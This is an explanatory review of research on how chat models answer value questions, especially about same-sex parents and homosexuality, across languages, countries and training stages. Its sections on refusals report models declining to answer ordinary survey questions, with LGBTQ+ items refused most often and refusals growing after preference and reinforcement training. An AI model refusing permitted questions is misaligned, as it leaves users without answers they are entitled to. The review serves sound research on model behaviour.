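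Some similarity between countries' scores was inevitable, because countries that share a language share the model's answers. Argentina, Ecuador, Mexico and Peru were each surveyed only in Spanish, so they all get the model's Spanish answers, however much their people disagree. More than half of Nigeria's score comes from the English answers, as does all of Britain's. This is reasonable if the aim is to know what users see, since a Nigerian who writes in English gets the English answer. But it means that language can't separate countries as finely as a survey does. The clustering on homosexuality and abortion is harder to explain this way, because it appeared across languages and not just among countries that share one.

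People in nearly every country reject political violence. On this item, by contrast, the model's scores varied more between countries than the public's did, and many were near the middle of the scale. The article suggests that the answers depended on how the model interpreted the phrase, including how severe the violence seemed. So changing the language can shift an answer even when cultures hardly differ on the question.

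### More permissive or more restrictive than the public?

The article is inconsistent about the direction of the gap. One passage describes the model as more restrictive than people in non-WEIRD countries on homosexuality, abortion and divorce. This is almost certainly a mistake, and the model was more permissive.

The appendix defines the gap as the survey average minus the model's average. If people in a country average 2 and the model averages 6, the gap is −4. The passage reports mostly negative gaps outside the WEIRD countries, which by this definition means the model was more accepting than the public. The article itself contains the same interpretation of negative gaps for the death penalty, suicide and prostitution.

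The signs can't settle the matter, because the article also reports negative gaps on bribery and tax cheating, where it describes the model as stricter than the public. A better reason is that, as Vicario and colleagues note, people in WEIRD countries are more accepting of homosexuality, abortion and divorce than people elsewhere. If the model's answers fall in the WEIRD range in every language, they must be more accepting than the views of a population that is less accepting than WEIRD countries.

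The finding is that GPT-4o-mini judges homosexuality less harshly in Arabic than Egyptians or Jordanians do, although a reader who took the faulty passage at face value would think the opposite. People who want a model to follow the norms of its users' society would object to this result, while those who want the same standard everywhere would be fairly content with it, at least on these items.

The finding also differs from what happened in 2024, when ChatGPT's explicit support for gay people fell by roughly half if users said they were conservative Muslims. An Arabic questionnaire is a much weaker hint about the user than a declared religion. But the sizes of the effects are not comparable, because the experiments used different models and one collected numbers while the other collected several paragraphs of prose.

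### Newer models and reworded questions

The Political Compass is a popular online questionnaire with 62 statements, one of which concerns adoption by same-sex couples. It converts the answers into two scores from −10 to +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian). *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) gave the questionnaire to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language. The models saw one statement at a time, with no information about the user. The table shows the social scores, where a lower number is more libertarian.

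| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −3.9 | −3.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −5.3 | −6.7 | −7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.1 | −6.7 | −6.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.0 | −6.4 | −6.7 |
| Mistral Large | −5.3 | −6.6 | −7.4 |

GPT-3.5, the oldest of the five models, moved from clearly libertarian in English to just past the midpoint in French. The other four stayed firmly libertarian in all three languages. To check that a shift did not depend on a few statements, the team redrew the list at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the shift each time. The shifts in social score for GPT-4o and Mistral Large passed this check in both Spanish and French. For GPT-5.2, the newest model, the French shift passed only at the loosest of three thresholds, and the Spanish shift failed.

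The researchers then changed the wording, first by replacing the official Spanish and French questionnaires with new machine translations of the English one. Of the 13 shifts that had passed the check, 12 remained. Paraphrasing all three questionnaires by machine-translating them into German and back had a bigger effect. GPT-3.5 had been 2.1 points further right on economics in Spanish than in English, but the difference vanished with the paraphrased statements. Even within English, paraphrasing moved the economic scores of four models by between 0.9 and 2.5 points, as much as most changes of language did.

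On the social scores, the four models other than GPT-3.5 were more libertarian in Spanish and in French than in English on all three versions of the questionnaire, in all 24 comparisons. Many of the differences are small, and the comparisons are not independent, but such a regular pattern is unlikely to be pure noise. Levy Yeyati and colleagues stress that the shifts have no common direction, which holds only for the economic scores and for GPT-3.5.

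Calling this an adaptation to Spanish speakers is still hard to justify, because they live both in Spain, where same-sex couples can adopt, and in Peru, where public support for same-sex parents is low. The social score also doesn't show whether answers about adoption changed. It adds up answers to 43 statements, so a model could reverse one answer with little effect on the total.

Studies of European languages have found smaller differences. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) tested models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish on statements from voting advice websites, which match voters with parties. It combined repeated answers to several wordings of each statement, which should remove some of the effect of phrasing. According to the summary by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, overall differences between languages were negligible across the six models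 that gave stable enough answers. A few issues did differ, including environmental protection, which received more support in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

An average across a whole questionnaire can hide differences on single questions, which matter more to someone asking about adoption. In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) gave more than thirty models human-translated questions from a European values survey in eight languages, varying the order of the answer options and other formatting details. On some questions every model gave the same answer every time, while on others the answers split. All the models that were otherwise consistent and had been trained to follow instructions gave answers that depended on the language, but only on certain questions.

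### Languages outside Western Europe

The differences may be larger across a wider range of languages. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave the Political Compass test to seven models in 14 languages, with 11 paraphrases of each statement. Larger models were generally more left-wing and libertarian. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that in Polish, Turkish, Persian and Slovenian, the models either did not follow this trend or moved towards the centre or the authoritarian right. The Polish and Turkish results, at least, fit the idea that a model absorbs local opinion, since relatively few people in Poland or Turkey think same-sex couples make equally good parents.

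Results from Pakistan are similar but less reliable. Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, tested 13 models in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi. Three native speakers of each language checked the translations. OpenAI's GPT models moved from libertarian-left in English to authoritarian-left in the Pakistani languages, while Claude stayed libertarian. But the article describes the Sindhi answers as consistently libertarian-left in one place and as shifting to the authoritarian right in another. The models also answered in their own words, and a separate program converted each answer into a level of agreement. If that program was less accurate in Balochi than in English, its mistakes could look like a change of stance.

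The same team had four models write news headlines on 11 topics, including same-sex marriage and abortion. Headlines about same-sex marriage were the most polarised, with a slightly positive tone overall, while those about abortion were overwhelmingly negative. These results are weak evidence of the models' own stance, because the prompts specified which side each headline should take.

Changing the language can also change a model's answers a lot without bringing them closer to the views of the people who speak it. *Navigating the political compass* (2025) varied both the language of the questionnaire and a nationality assigned to the model. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues' summary, changing the language spread the scores about two and a half times as widely as changing the nationality. But *CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that Durmus and colleagues found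 in 2023 that naming a nationality brought answers much closer to that country's survey results than switching to its language did. These findings can both be right, because the first concerns how far answers move, not whether they move towards a particular public's views.

*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) found a similar mismatch in Arabic. The researchers had a model called JEV answer questions about cultural values as an imaginary Saudi or American would. Writing the questions in Arabic had an effect of 29.5 points, while describing the imaginary person in Arabic had an effect of only 3.9 points. Without an imaginary person, the Arabic questions did not make JEV's answers any more Saudi. The study used only one Arabic translation, so the effect may come from that translation and not from Arabic in general.

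### Different values or worse answers?

A model that answers differently in Hindi may have learned something about Indian values, or it may just be worse at Hindi. Some of the best evidence on this comes from *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 openly downloadable models on moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One set of dilemmas came with judgments collected separately from speakers of each language, so the team could compare a model's answers in each language with the views of people who speak it.

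The models matched some communities' judgments better than others', which suggests that they don't take on a community's values along with its language. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the majority's judgments, they scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation cannot explain these differences, because that set had not been translated. On another set, the models matched Chinese annotators' judgments slightly better when answering in Russian than in Chinese.

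The team also examined how one model, Qwen3.5-27B, explained its choices. In five of the languages, it mostly weighed the consequences of an action. In Hindi, it appealed to duty more often, which Farid and colleagues think is broadly consistent with research on moral norms in South Asia. Yet the models' verdicts matched speakers' judgments worst in Hindi.

These results cover moral dilemmas in general, not homosexuality or family life specifically, but they are a reason to be cautious about claims that a model "adapts" to a language. Asked whether two women should raise a child, a model may answer differently in Hindi than in English and still not give an answer that most Hindi speakers would share.

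### Refusals

The language of a question also affects how often a model refuses to answer. Pistilli and colleagues built CIVICS, a set of 699 statements on contested social issues, from publications by bodies such as governments, civil rights groups and national news agencies. The statements come from nine national contexts and are in English, French, German, Italian and Turkish. Native or near-native speakers chose them, and each expresses a clear position. One calls for international initiatives against new "LGBTphobic legislation".

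Of the 699 statements, 194 concern LGBTQI rights, including 47 from France, 46 from Italy and 20 from Turkey. Only 33 concern surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for other people to raise. Of those, 27 are in English, from Canada, Britain and Singapore, and the other six are from Italy. The collection is therefore of very little use for studying how answers about surrogacy vary across languages.

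The researchers tested openly downloadable models in two ways. In the first, they gave a model a statement and asked it to agree or disagree. They then used the probabilities the model calculates for each possible next word to compare how likely it was to give each reply. A model cannot refuse this test because it doesn't have to write anything. In the second, the models wrote free-text answers, as a chatbot would, and some declined to comment.

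Models differed in what they refused, but they consistently refused more often when the statement was in English, including when it had been translated into English. The translated statements are better evidence that language affects refusals, because an Italian statement about adoption and its English translation should make the same claim. An Italian statement and a Canadian one may make quite different claims, so a gap in refusals between them could come from the content.

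These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the result may not hold for current ones. If it does, an Italian asking in Italian would get an answer that expresses a view, while an American asking the same question in English would get a neutral one, so a developer aiming for neutrality would have achieved it mainly in English.

*Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias* also counted refusals, but a refusal had a different meaning in that study. The researchers took Human Rights Watch news items on 17 topics, including women's and children's rights, and had a language model turn them into sensitive questions. They kept the English questions and translated them into Chinese, German, Hindi, Korean and Spanish. For each question, they asked for one acceptable and one unacceptable answer.

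One question was how Mozambique can deal with pregnant students and teenage mothers leaving school. When the researchers asked the model for an unacceptable answer, it refused in English, Korean, Chinese and Hindi. In Spanish, it wrote that schools should expel pregnant students to protect the integrity of the education system. In German, it wrote that the students should just stay at home.

The model had been told to write something unacceptable, so the test shows how readily a model carries out a bad instruction in each language. These answers don't show that it holds harsher views of young mothers in Spanish and German, and its stance on pregnant students could be the same in all six languages.

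To compare two languages, the researchers counted the questions that the model refused in only one of them. If *b* is the number refused only in the first language and *c* the number refused only in the second, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). Questions refused in both languages or in neither do not affect the statistic. With 30 refusals only in Hindi and 10 only in Spanish, for instance, the statistic would be 20² / 40 = 10, well above the threshold of about 3.84 for statistical significance.

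The team ran this test on 15 pairs of languages for each of nine topics, and 127 of the 135 comparisons showed a significant difference. Refusals were most common in Hindi, Chinese and Korean and least common in Spanish and German. English stood out for refusals in CIVICS, but the two findings are compatible because CIVICS measured refusals to comment on statements such as a government's position on gay rights, while this test measured refusals to write something harmful.

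The acceptable answers, which are closer to what an ordinary user would see, also differed between languages, partly in how much information they contained. When asked how Malaysia should respond to allegations that refugees had been tortured, the model proposed concrete steps in English, Chinese and German but gave a shorter, vaguer answer in Hindi. If the same thing happened with a question about how children of same-sex couples fare, a Hindi speaker might get the right conclusion without the studies behind it, and would have less basis for judging whether it was true.

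### Guessing the country from the language

When a question is about the law, a model may treat its language as a sign of where the user lives. Basu, Kolari and Yu (2025), in *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities*, asked five models in six languages about things that are legal in some countries and illegal in others, such as owning a gun or drinking at 18. They never said where the user was. By their standard, a good answer would point out that the law varies. When the question was in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen3 instead assumed that the user was in China and explained only Chinese law.

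GPT-5 did better, averaging 4.85 out of 5 across the six languages for its answers on legality, compared with 3.38 for Qwen3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the answers against a fixed set of criteria, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

Basu and colleagues report no results on adoption or surrogacy, but the same assumption could do harm there. Someone who asks in Chinese whether two men can adopt a child together may live in Taiwan, where this is legal. A question in Spanish may come from Spain, which allows same-sex couples to adopt jointly, or from Ecuador, which does not. A model that guessed the wrong country would give a couple in Ecuador false hope, or might discourage a couple in Spain from applying. It would do better to ask which country the user lives in.

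## How well do models describe a society's views, and can their own views be measured?

A chat model can use the fact that a user lives in Nigeria in several ways. It can predict public opinion, for example by estimating how many Nigerians think same-sex couples make equally good parents. It can role-play, answering whether they do as a Nigerian would. Or it can take the user's location into account when a Nigerian asks that question and wants an answer. Researchers often test one of these uses and draw conclusions about another.

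The 2024 experiment with ChatGPT and Bard tested how the chatbots answered users. Most research on the "cultural alignment" of models tests prediction or role-play instead, partly because researchers can check the results against surveys, but a survey can't show what a chatbot ought to tell a Nigerian user.

A model can also predict that a society will condemn something without condemning it in its own answer. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked an Anthropic model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. With no country mentioned, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% and mostly chose "depends on the situation". When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would answer, the probability of "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9%. This prediction was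 inaccurate, since only about 31% of Russians chose that option, but correcting it would not have required the model to change its own answer.

### Predicting what people say

The question about premarital sex comes from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions that Durmus and colleagues took from the WVS and Pew's global surveys. They compared the probability a language model assigned to each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. Naming a country moved the answers towards that country's results, but translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not move them towards the answers of people who speak those languages.

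One question was whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protests. When asked how someone from Turkey would answer, the model answered that the government should be able to prevent this, the view of 57% of Turkish respondents. When asked the same question in Turkish, it gave an answer defending free speech. The model had evidently learned something about Turkish opinion, but asking in Turkish was not enough to make its answer reflect that opinion.

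*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested the predictions of four much stronger models: Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models predicted ten WVS indicators, including the justifiability of homosexuality and abortion, national pride, trust in other people and the importance of God, for 40 countries. Each country had taken part in at least three rounds of the survey between about 1999 and 2023.

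The researchers asked each model to estimate how a population's answers would be distributed. On homosexuality, for example, the model gave a probability for each point on the survey's ten-point scale. One version of the prompt described only "a population of adults". Another named the country, and the most detailed one also named the year, as in "adults living in Argentina in 2017". The researchers asked each model every question ten times and averaged the results.

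They then combined the indicators into a position on a two-axis map. One axis runs from traditional to secular values and includes the abortion item. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and includes the homosexuality item. On average, countries lie 0.40 units from the centre of the map. In the table, "error" is the average distance between a model's estimate and a country's most recent surveyed position.

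| Model | Error, no country named | Error, country named | Average lag, years | Share of steady change captured | Reversals reproduced, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.53 | 0.15 | 4.5 | 56% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 7.0 | 45% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 6.0 | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.62 | 0.24 | 4.7 | 68% | 0 |

Naming the country cut the error by more than half for every model. Adding the year made almost no difference. Iran had the smallest average error and Thailand the largest, followed by South Korea, Japan and Taiwan.

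To measure the lag, the team gave each model only the country's name and checked which past survey its estimate most resembled. For Claude, that survey was on average 7.0 years older than the country's latest one. Some of this lag comes from the method, because estimates can be matched only to existing surveys, so errors in any direction can make a model look out of date but never ahead. Inaccuracy probably doesn't explain all of the lag, since Qwen had the largest errors and one of the shortest lags. The latest surveys are themselves several years old, so the models' picture of present opinion is even more out of date than these figures suggest.

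The models also understated change. They captured roughly half to two thirds of the movement in the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction. Six other countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe) had reversed course. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's estimates turned sharply at the right survey and moved at least half as far as the country had. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and country met both conditions.

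This weakness could matter for same-sex parenting. In the countries Ipsos polls regularly, average agreement that same-sex couples can raise children successfully has fallen since 2021, so a model that extrapolated from earlier liberalisation would get the direction wrong. Daryani and colleagues did not test this, and their main results concern positions on the map, not single questions. Homosexuality is one of five components of one of the map's axes, and they left it out for Egypt, Iraq, Morocco, Peru and Turkey because of gaps in the survey data. In their supplement, the models' average estimate of acceptance of homosexuality was 4.32 out of 10, compared with 3.58 among survey respondents, although the two averages may weight countries differently.

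Older models also made countries look much more alike than they are. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilities that models assigned to pairs of sentences, such as "In the United States abortion is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". It converted these probabilities into scores from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). The survey scores had a variance of 0.075, compared with 0.004 to 0.021 for the models' scores. The average survey score was −0.58, but every model's average was above zero.

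The researchers replaced missing survey answers with 0 on a scale that starts at 1, so anyone who declined to answer counted as stricter than "never justifiable". This lowers the survey averages, though probably not enough to explain the large gap. The bigger limitation is that the models they tested, such as GPT-2, were tiny, with at most 774 million parameters.

Most of the flattening of differences between countries has disappeared in the newer models. Daryani and colleagues compared the spread of countries in each model's estimates with the spread in the surveys, on both axes, and found that the models' spread was significantly narrower in three of the eight comparisons. The clearest case was Claude on the traditional-to-secular axis, where its estimates were about two thirds as spread out as the survey results. This is compatible with the earlier finding that GPT-4o-mini's answers on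 homosexuality stayed in the Western range whatever the language, because that study collected the model's own answers. A model can describe Egypt and Sweden as far apart and still give people from both countries the same reply.

### Answering as someone from the country

In 2024, Tao and colleagues recommended cultural prompting, a form of role-play, as a way to bring a model's answers closer to a country's values. According to Daryani and colleagues, recent studies have found that naming a country can do this, especially when its language is well represented in the training text. But answers that are closer to the national average may still exaggerate a country's views. When role-playing a Russian, the Anthropic model was more than twice as likely to condemn premarital sex as real Russians were.

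Adding personal details to prompts has not solved this. In *The Generation Gap*, Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024) told ChatGPT to suppose it came from a particular country and age group. For the United States, this brought its answers no closer to those of the specified age group in eight of 13 categories of values.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, tested whether models could imitate individual survey respondents. They sampled 100 people from the World Values Survey and gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 each person's sex, age, education, religion and other details. The models then answered 16 questions about gender, politics and religion as that person. On the gender questions, the models picked the person's exact answer 30% to 42% of the time, depending on the model and method. Yu and colleagues describe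 overall accuracy as slightly above random.

One of the questions is whether children suffer when their mother works for pay. Like the question about same-sex parents, it mixes a factual claim with a moral one. The paper's example is a married, highly educated Western European man aged 65 or over with no religion. When asked directly for his answer, the model chose "strongly disagree" and called the belief outdated, but it chose "disagree" when told to reason step by step.

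In another method, the model first wrote five claims for each of the man's characteristics. All five for people born in the 1950s were that children suffer, and all five for highly educated people were that children do not. The model then answered "disagree". The paper does not give the man's real answer, so the example cannot show which method predicted it correctly.

On another question, a man born in the 1970s with a middle level of education had actually agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. The model, answering for him, chose "strongly disagree" and explained that he valued education equally for both. On half the questions, all the claims the models wrote took the same side, whatever the person's background. A role-played answer can therefore contain much of the model's usual answer, which makes it an unreliable guide to both the person's views and the model's.

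### Can a survey question measure a model's own stance?

Researchers can try to measure a model's own stance by asking it a survey question without mentioning any country or person, but the reply is weak evidence of a stance if it changes when they reorder the prompt or rephrase an instruction. Liu and colleagues put 249 WVS questions to models from the GPT-3.5 era in eight formats that differed slightly in wording, numbering and order. On 56.3% of the questions, the eight prompts did not all produce the same answer.

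That figure overstates the inconsistency, because one differing answer out of eight was enough for a question to count as inconsistent. On 68.1% of the questions, at least six of the eight prompts produced the same answer. Liu and colleagues also report that on 95.5% of the questions, more than half the answers fell on the most common option or one next to it. That test is too lenient for measuring stance, because "agree" and "disagree" are next to each other on a four-point scale, so a model could switch between them and still pass. The 45 questions with the most scattered answers included some on sexual freedom.

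Multiple-choice results record only the chosen option, so they also leave out text that a user would see. When Durmus and colleagues let their model explain its answer on premarital sex, it wrote that as an AI system it had no personal beliefs on such issues.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared models' multiple-choice and free-text answers. They used about 8,000 questions, including translations, and had a language model judge which side each free-text answer supported. Large models, including GPT-4o, were fairly consistent across rewordings, translations and formats, though a little less consistent in free text than in multiple choice. On rewordings and related questions, they were about as consistent as human participants.

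The models were less consistent on controversial topics. Llama 3 gave compatible answers to different questions about women's rights, but its answers about euthanasia contradicted one another almost as much as the measure allowed. Some disagreement between answers to related questions is reasonable. A person can think euthanasia is wrong and still want it to be legal, or prefer that children have a mother and a father and still support adoption by two men.

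How researchers get an answer from a model matters too. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 WVS questions to four fairly small models, with and without asking them to reason first. In some runs the model always chose the most probable next word, and in others it chose words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do. Libovický compared the answers with those of the American public, using the average squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

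By that measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians 0.069. A Mistral model that reasoned before answering was 0.022 from the American public when its words were drawn at random, but 0.188 when the most probable words were used. Depending on the method, a researcher could therefore report that the model was about as close to Americans as Western countries are to each other, or much further from them than Germans are from Iranians.

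Libovický also checked whether the models' answers to different questions were related to one another in the way people's are. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The setting that brought Mistral closest to the American averages made the links between its answers much more rigid than those among real respondents. A model can therefore match a country's average on each question without reproducing the outlook of anyone who lives there.

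### Are newer models steadier?

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten indicators to 12 models, most of them small or fairly old, using 30 different sets of instructions. The instructions varied in phrasing and were neutral, friendly or combative in tone. For each model and question, the researchers calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(*s* + *p*) / *c*

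Here *s* is the standard deviation of the answers when the same prompt is repeated, *p* is the standard deviation across the different instructions, and *c* is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. If repeats vary by 0.3 points, instructions by 1.2 and models by 2.5, the ratio is 0.6. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences between models, which happened in 49 of the 117 usable combinations of model and question (42%). Abortion was the least reliable item, with a median ratio of 1.38, while homosexuality was more reliable, at 0.57.

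Models behaved very differently on the homosexuality question, despite its low ratio. GPT-4o and three other models always answered 10, the most accepting score. Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer under all 30 sets of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the newer models in the test, gave a different number from its reference answer in 25 of 29 variations. The standard deviation was only 1.23 points on the ten-point scale, so this does not mean that Claude kept switching between acceptance and condemnation.

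A high ratio can mislead as well. If all the models gave nearly the same answer, *c* would be tiny and the ratio could exceed 1 even though their stance was clear. The instructions also told each model it was human, so the test involved some role-play and did not strictly measure the models' own answers.

In newer work, models' predictions of survey answers seem fairly stable when the prompt changes. Daryani and colleagues cite Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), who found correlations above 0.96 between the distributions of answers that models gave for WVS questions before and after such changes. Answers seem less stable in research on cultural alignment more broadly. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) summarises work by Khan and colleagues (2025), who found that trivial format changes could shift answers by more than the differences observed between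 cultures. No study seems to have put the same reworded questions to successive generations of models, so it is hard to say how much more stable the models' own answers have become.

A chatbot's answer to a survey question may not predict what it tells users, even if that answer never changes. The same summary reports that Shen and colleagues (2025) compared three common ways of measuring a model's values and found that the results correlated only weakly with its behaviour in situations where those values mattered.

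### Testing stance on same-sex parents

A careful test would start by splitting the WVS statement into its factual and moral parts. Researchers could ask a chatbot how children raised by two fathers do at school and mark the answer for accuracy. They could also ask whether two men should be allowed to adopt and whether a child ought to have a mother and a father. Answers to these questions may express a moral view.

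Each question would need many wordings, written or checked by native speakers. A "yes" should favour same-sex parents in half of the wordings and count against them in the other half. Otherwise, a model that tends to answer "yes" regardless of the question would appear to support or oppose them depending on the phrasing.

A study should rely mainly on free-text answers, since those are what users read, and add multiple-choice questions for comparison. The people who classify the answers should not know which country the prompt mentioned, and the study should report how often they agree with one another. Refusals and answers that set out both sides need their own categories, because scoring a refusal as the midpoint of the scale would record a moderate opinion that the model never gave.

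The researchers should also test how the same version of each model predicts opinion, role-plays and answers users, and how it answers when no country is mentioned. Suppose a model correctly predicts that most Nigerians reject the WVS statement, yet gives a Nigerian and a Swede the same answer. Ignorance of Nigerian opinion could not explain that result. If the model instead exaggerates Nigerian opposition and also gives the Nigerian a less supportive answer, a stereotype is a plausible explanation.

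Asking three questions in 20 wordings each, for six kinds of user and with ten repeats, would produce 3,600 answers per model. The number of wordings matters more than the number of repeats, because repeating one sentence a hundred times shows only how the model responds to that sentence. Using many wordings also shows how much answers change with phrasing alone. If mentioning Nigeria lowers the share of supportive answers by five percentage points, but rephrasing the question typically changes it by eight, results from a single wording would not show whether the model had adapted to the country.

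## What makes a model's answers diverge?

A careful test could show that a chatbot answers a Nigerian and a Swede differently, but it might not show why. The cause could be the text the model learned from, its post-training, or something the company added later, such as stored memory or a filter. Each should affect the answers differently. If the training text is responsible, the answer should change with the language of the question. If the model tends to agree with its users, mentioning a religion should be enough to change the answer, even in English.

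### The text in each language

A model learns what people say in Polish about gay parents mainly from Polish text. If much of that text is hostile, next-word prediction should make hostile answers more likely in Polish than in Swedish.

The best experiment on this mechanism concerns politics. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama 2, a downloadable model that had seen little Chinese, on news articles scripted by the Chinese government. After 6,400 articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original almost 80% of the time (50% would mean no change). Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect in the same direction. The effect remained after the researchers put each version through standard English-language post-training.

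A small amount of text may affect a model with limited Chinese more than a commercial one, but commercial models show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, ChatGPT and Claude models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. This is a correlation, but it doesn't seem to come simply from using a language other than English. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching from English to Mandarin moved all 11 models towards pro-China positions, while switching to Portuguese had about a seventh of the effect.

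Something similar could happen with questions about same-sex parents asked in Russian. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for 34 European languages, argues that Russia's law against "LGBT propaganda" makes Russian web text on the subject one-sided by suppressing opposing views. The developers therefore filtered the Russian text by topic before training. They did not test the model for bias or compare it with an unfiltered version, so the filter's effect is unknown.

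Morch and Braun (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models*. They gave models extra training on text from queer communities and progressive media, and anti-LGBTQ bias fell on average, though not for every model or identity.

A model can give a hostile answer about same-sex parents without copying a hostile article. Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 answers to moral dilemmas back to training text and found only about 3% verbatim overlap, so searching the training text for matching sentences would miss most of that text's influence.

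If the text available in each language causes the divergence, changing only the language of a question about same-sex parents should shift a model's answer towards what people publish in that language, which may differ from what most speakers think. Models should also give similar answers for countries that share a language. Results in Arabic fit this prediction. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked models survey questions about 14 Arabic-speaking countries. The models gave the same answer for all 14 countries on 66.5% of the questions in Arabic, compared with 46.5% in English.

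GPT-4o-mini's answers on homosexuality stayed in the Western range in every language. Either English text outweighed text in other languages in its training data, or post-training evened out the differences between languages.

### Examples and ratings

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training on ratings of competing answers. The examples may influence a chatbot's values more than the ratings do, although critics of those values often blame the people who rate the answers.

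*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration, through both stages and found that fine-tuning changed them quickly. One small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The same model became 15 points more likely to support immigration after training on Alpaca, a set of synthetic examples. Developers usually choose these datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, so they could give it a stance on a moral question without intending to.

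Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the model's answers little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differed mostly in style and took much the same position. When they paired answers that took opposite sides, some training methods changed the model's answers much more. Training on one of the popular datasets still reduced neutral answers on abortion by up to 13 points, which would matter to a developer who wanted neutrality.

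A majority among the examples can also become a larger majority in the answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, mixed the majority opinions of two American groups in proportions from 0% to 100%, using groups defined by party, education or religion. They then calculated an agreement score:

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of questions on which the model's answer matches the first and the second group's majority. If 70% of the training examples reflected the first group's opinions, the score was generally above 0.7 on the questions covered in training. The imbalance shrank when the model reasoned before answering. By this logic, a developer whose examples mostly favour same-sex parents could end up with a model that favours them almost every time.

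Training in English can also affect answers in other languages. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) compared two kinds of English-only post-training on a model that had previously learned compassion towards animals. Training on coding preserved that compassion better than training on general helpfulness, by 32 points on English questions and 26 points on questions in other languages.

If post-training of this kind shapes answers about same-sex parents, they should be similar across languages and differ more between developers than between users. Bard and ChatGPT fit the second prediction in 2024. But some models are far more uniform across languages than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss ballot questions to models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9% of the time, and a Mistral model only 50%. Post-training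 may explain some of that gap, but so may Mistral's weaker Romansh. None of these experiments varied the raters' nationality or the guidelines they followed, so it is plausible but untested that a mostly American group of raters influences the answers.

### Safety training

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. If most of the training examples are in English, a model may answer questions about a topic more cautiously in English than in Thai or Arabic.

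The most relevant evidence comes from Zahraei and colleagues, who tested 26 models, some at several stages of training, on survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Of these questions, 29 were sensitive, including some on accepting LGBTQ+ people. One large open model, OLMo 3, refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after fine-tuning, 18.6% after preference training and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The answers it did give did not become less accurate. Across the models, LGBTQ+ questions had the highest refusal rate of any sensitive topic, at 42%.

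A model that refuses to answer still assigns probabilities to the possible answers. The researchers compared these probabilities with the surveys. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the average response, the suppressed answers scored 0.718 and the answers that models gave freely scored 0.690. The difference is small and the two groups contain different questions, so this is weak evidence that suppressed answers match the surveys better.

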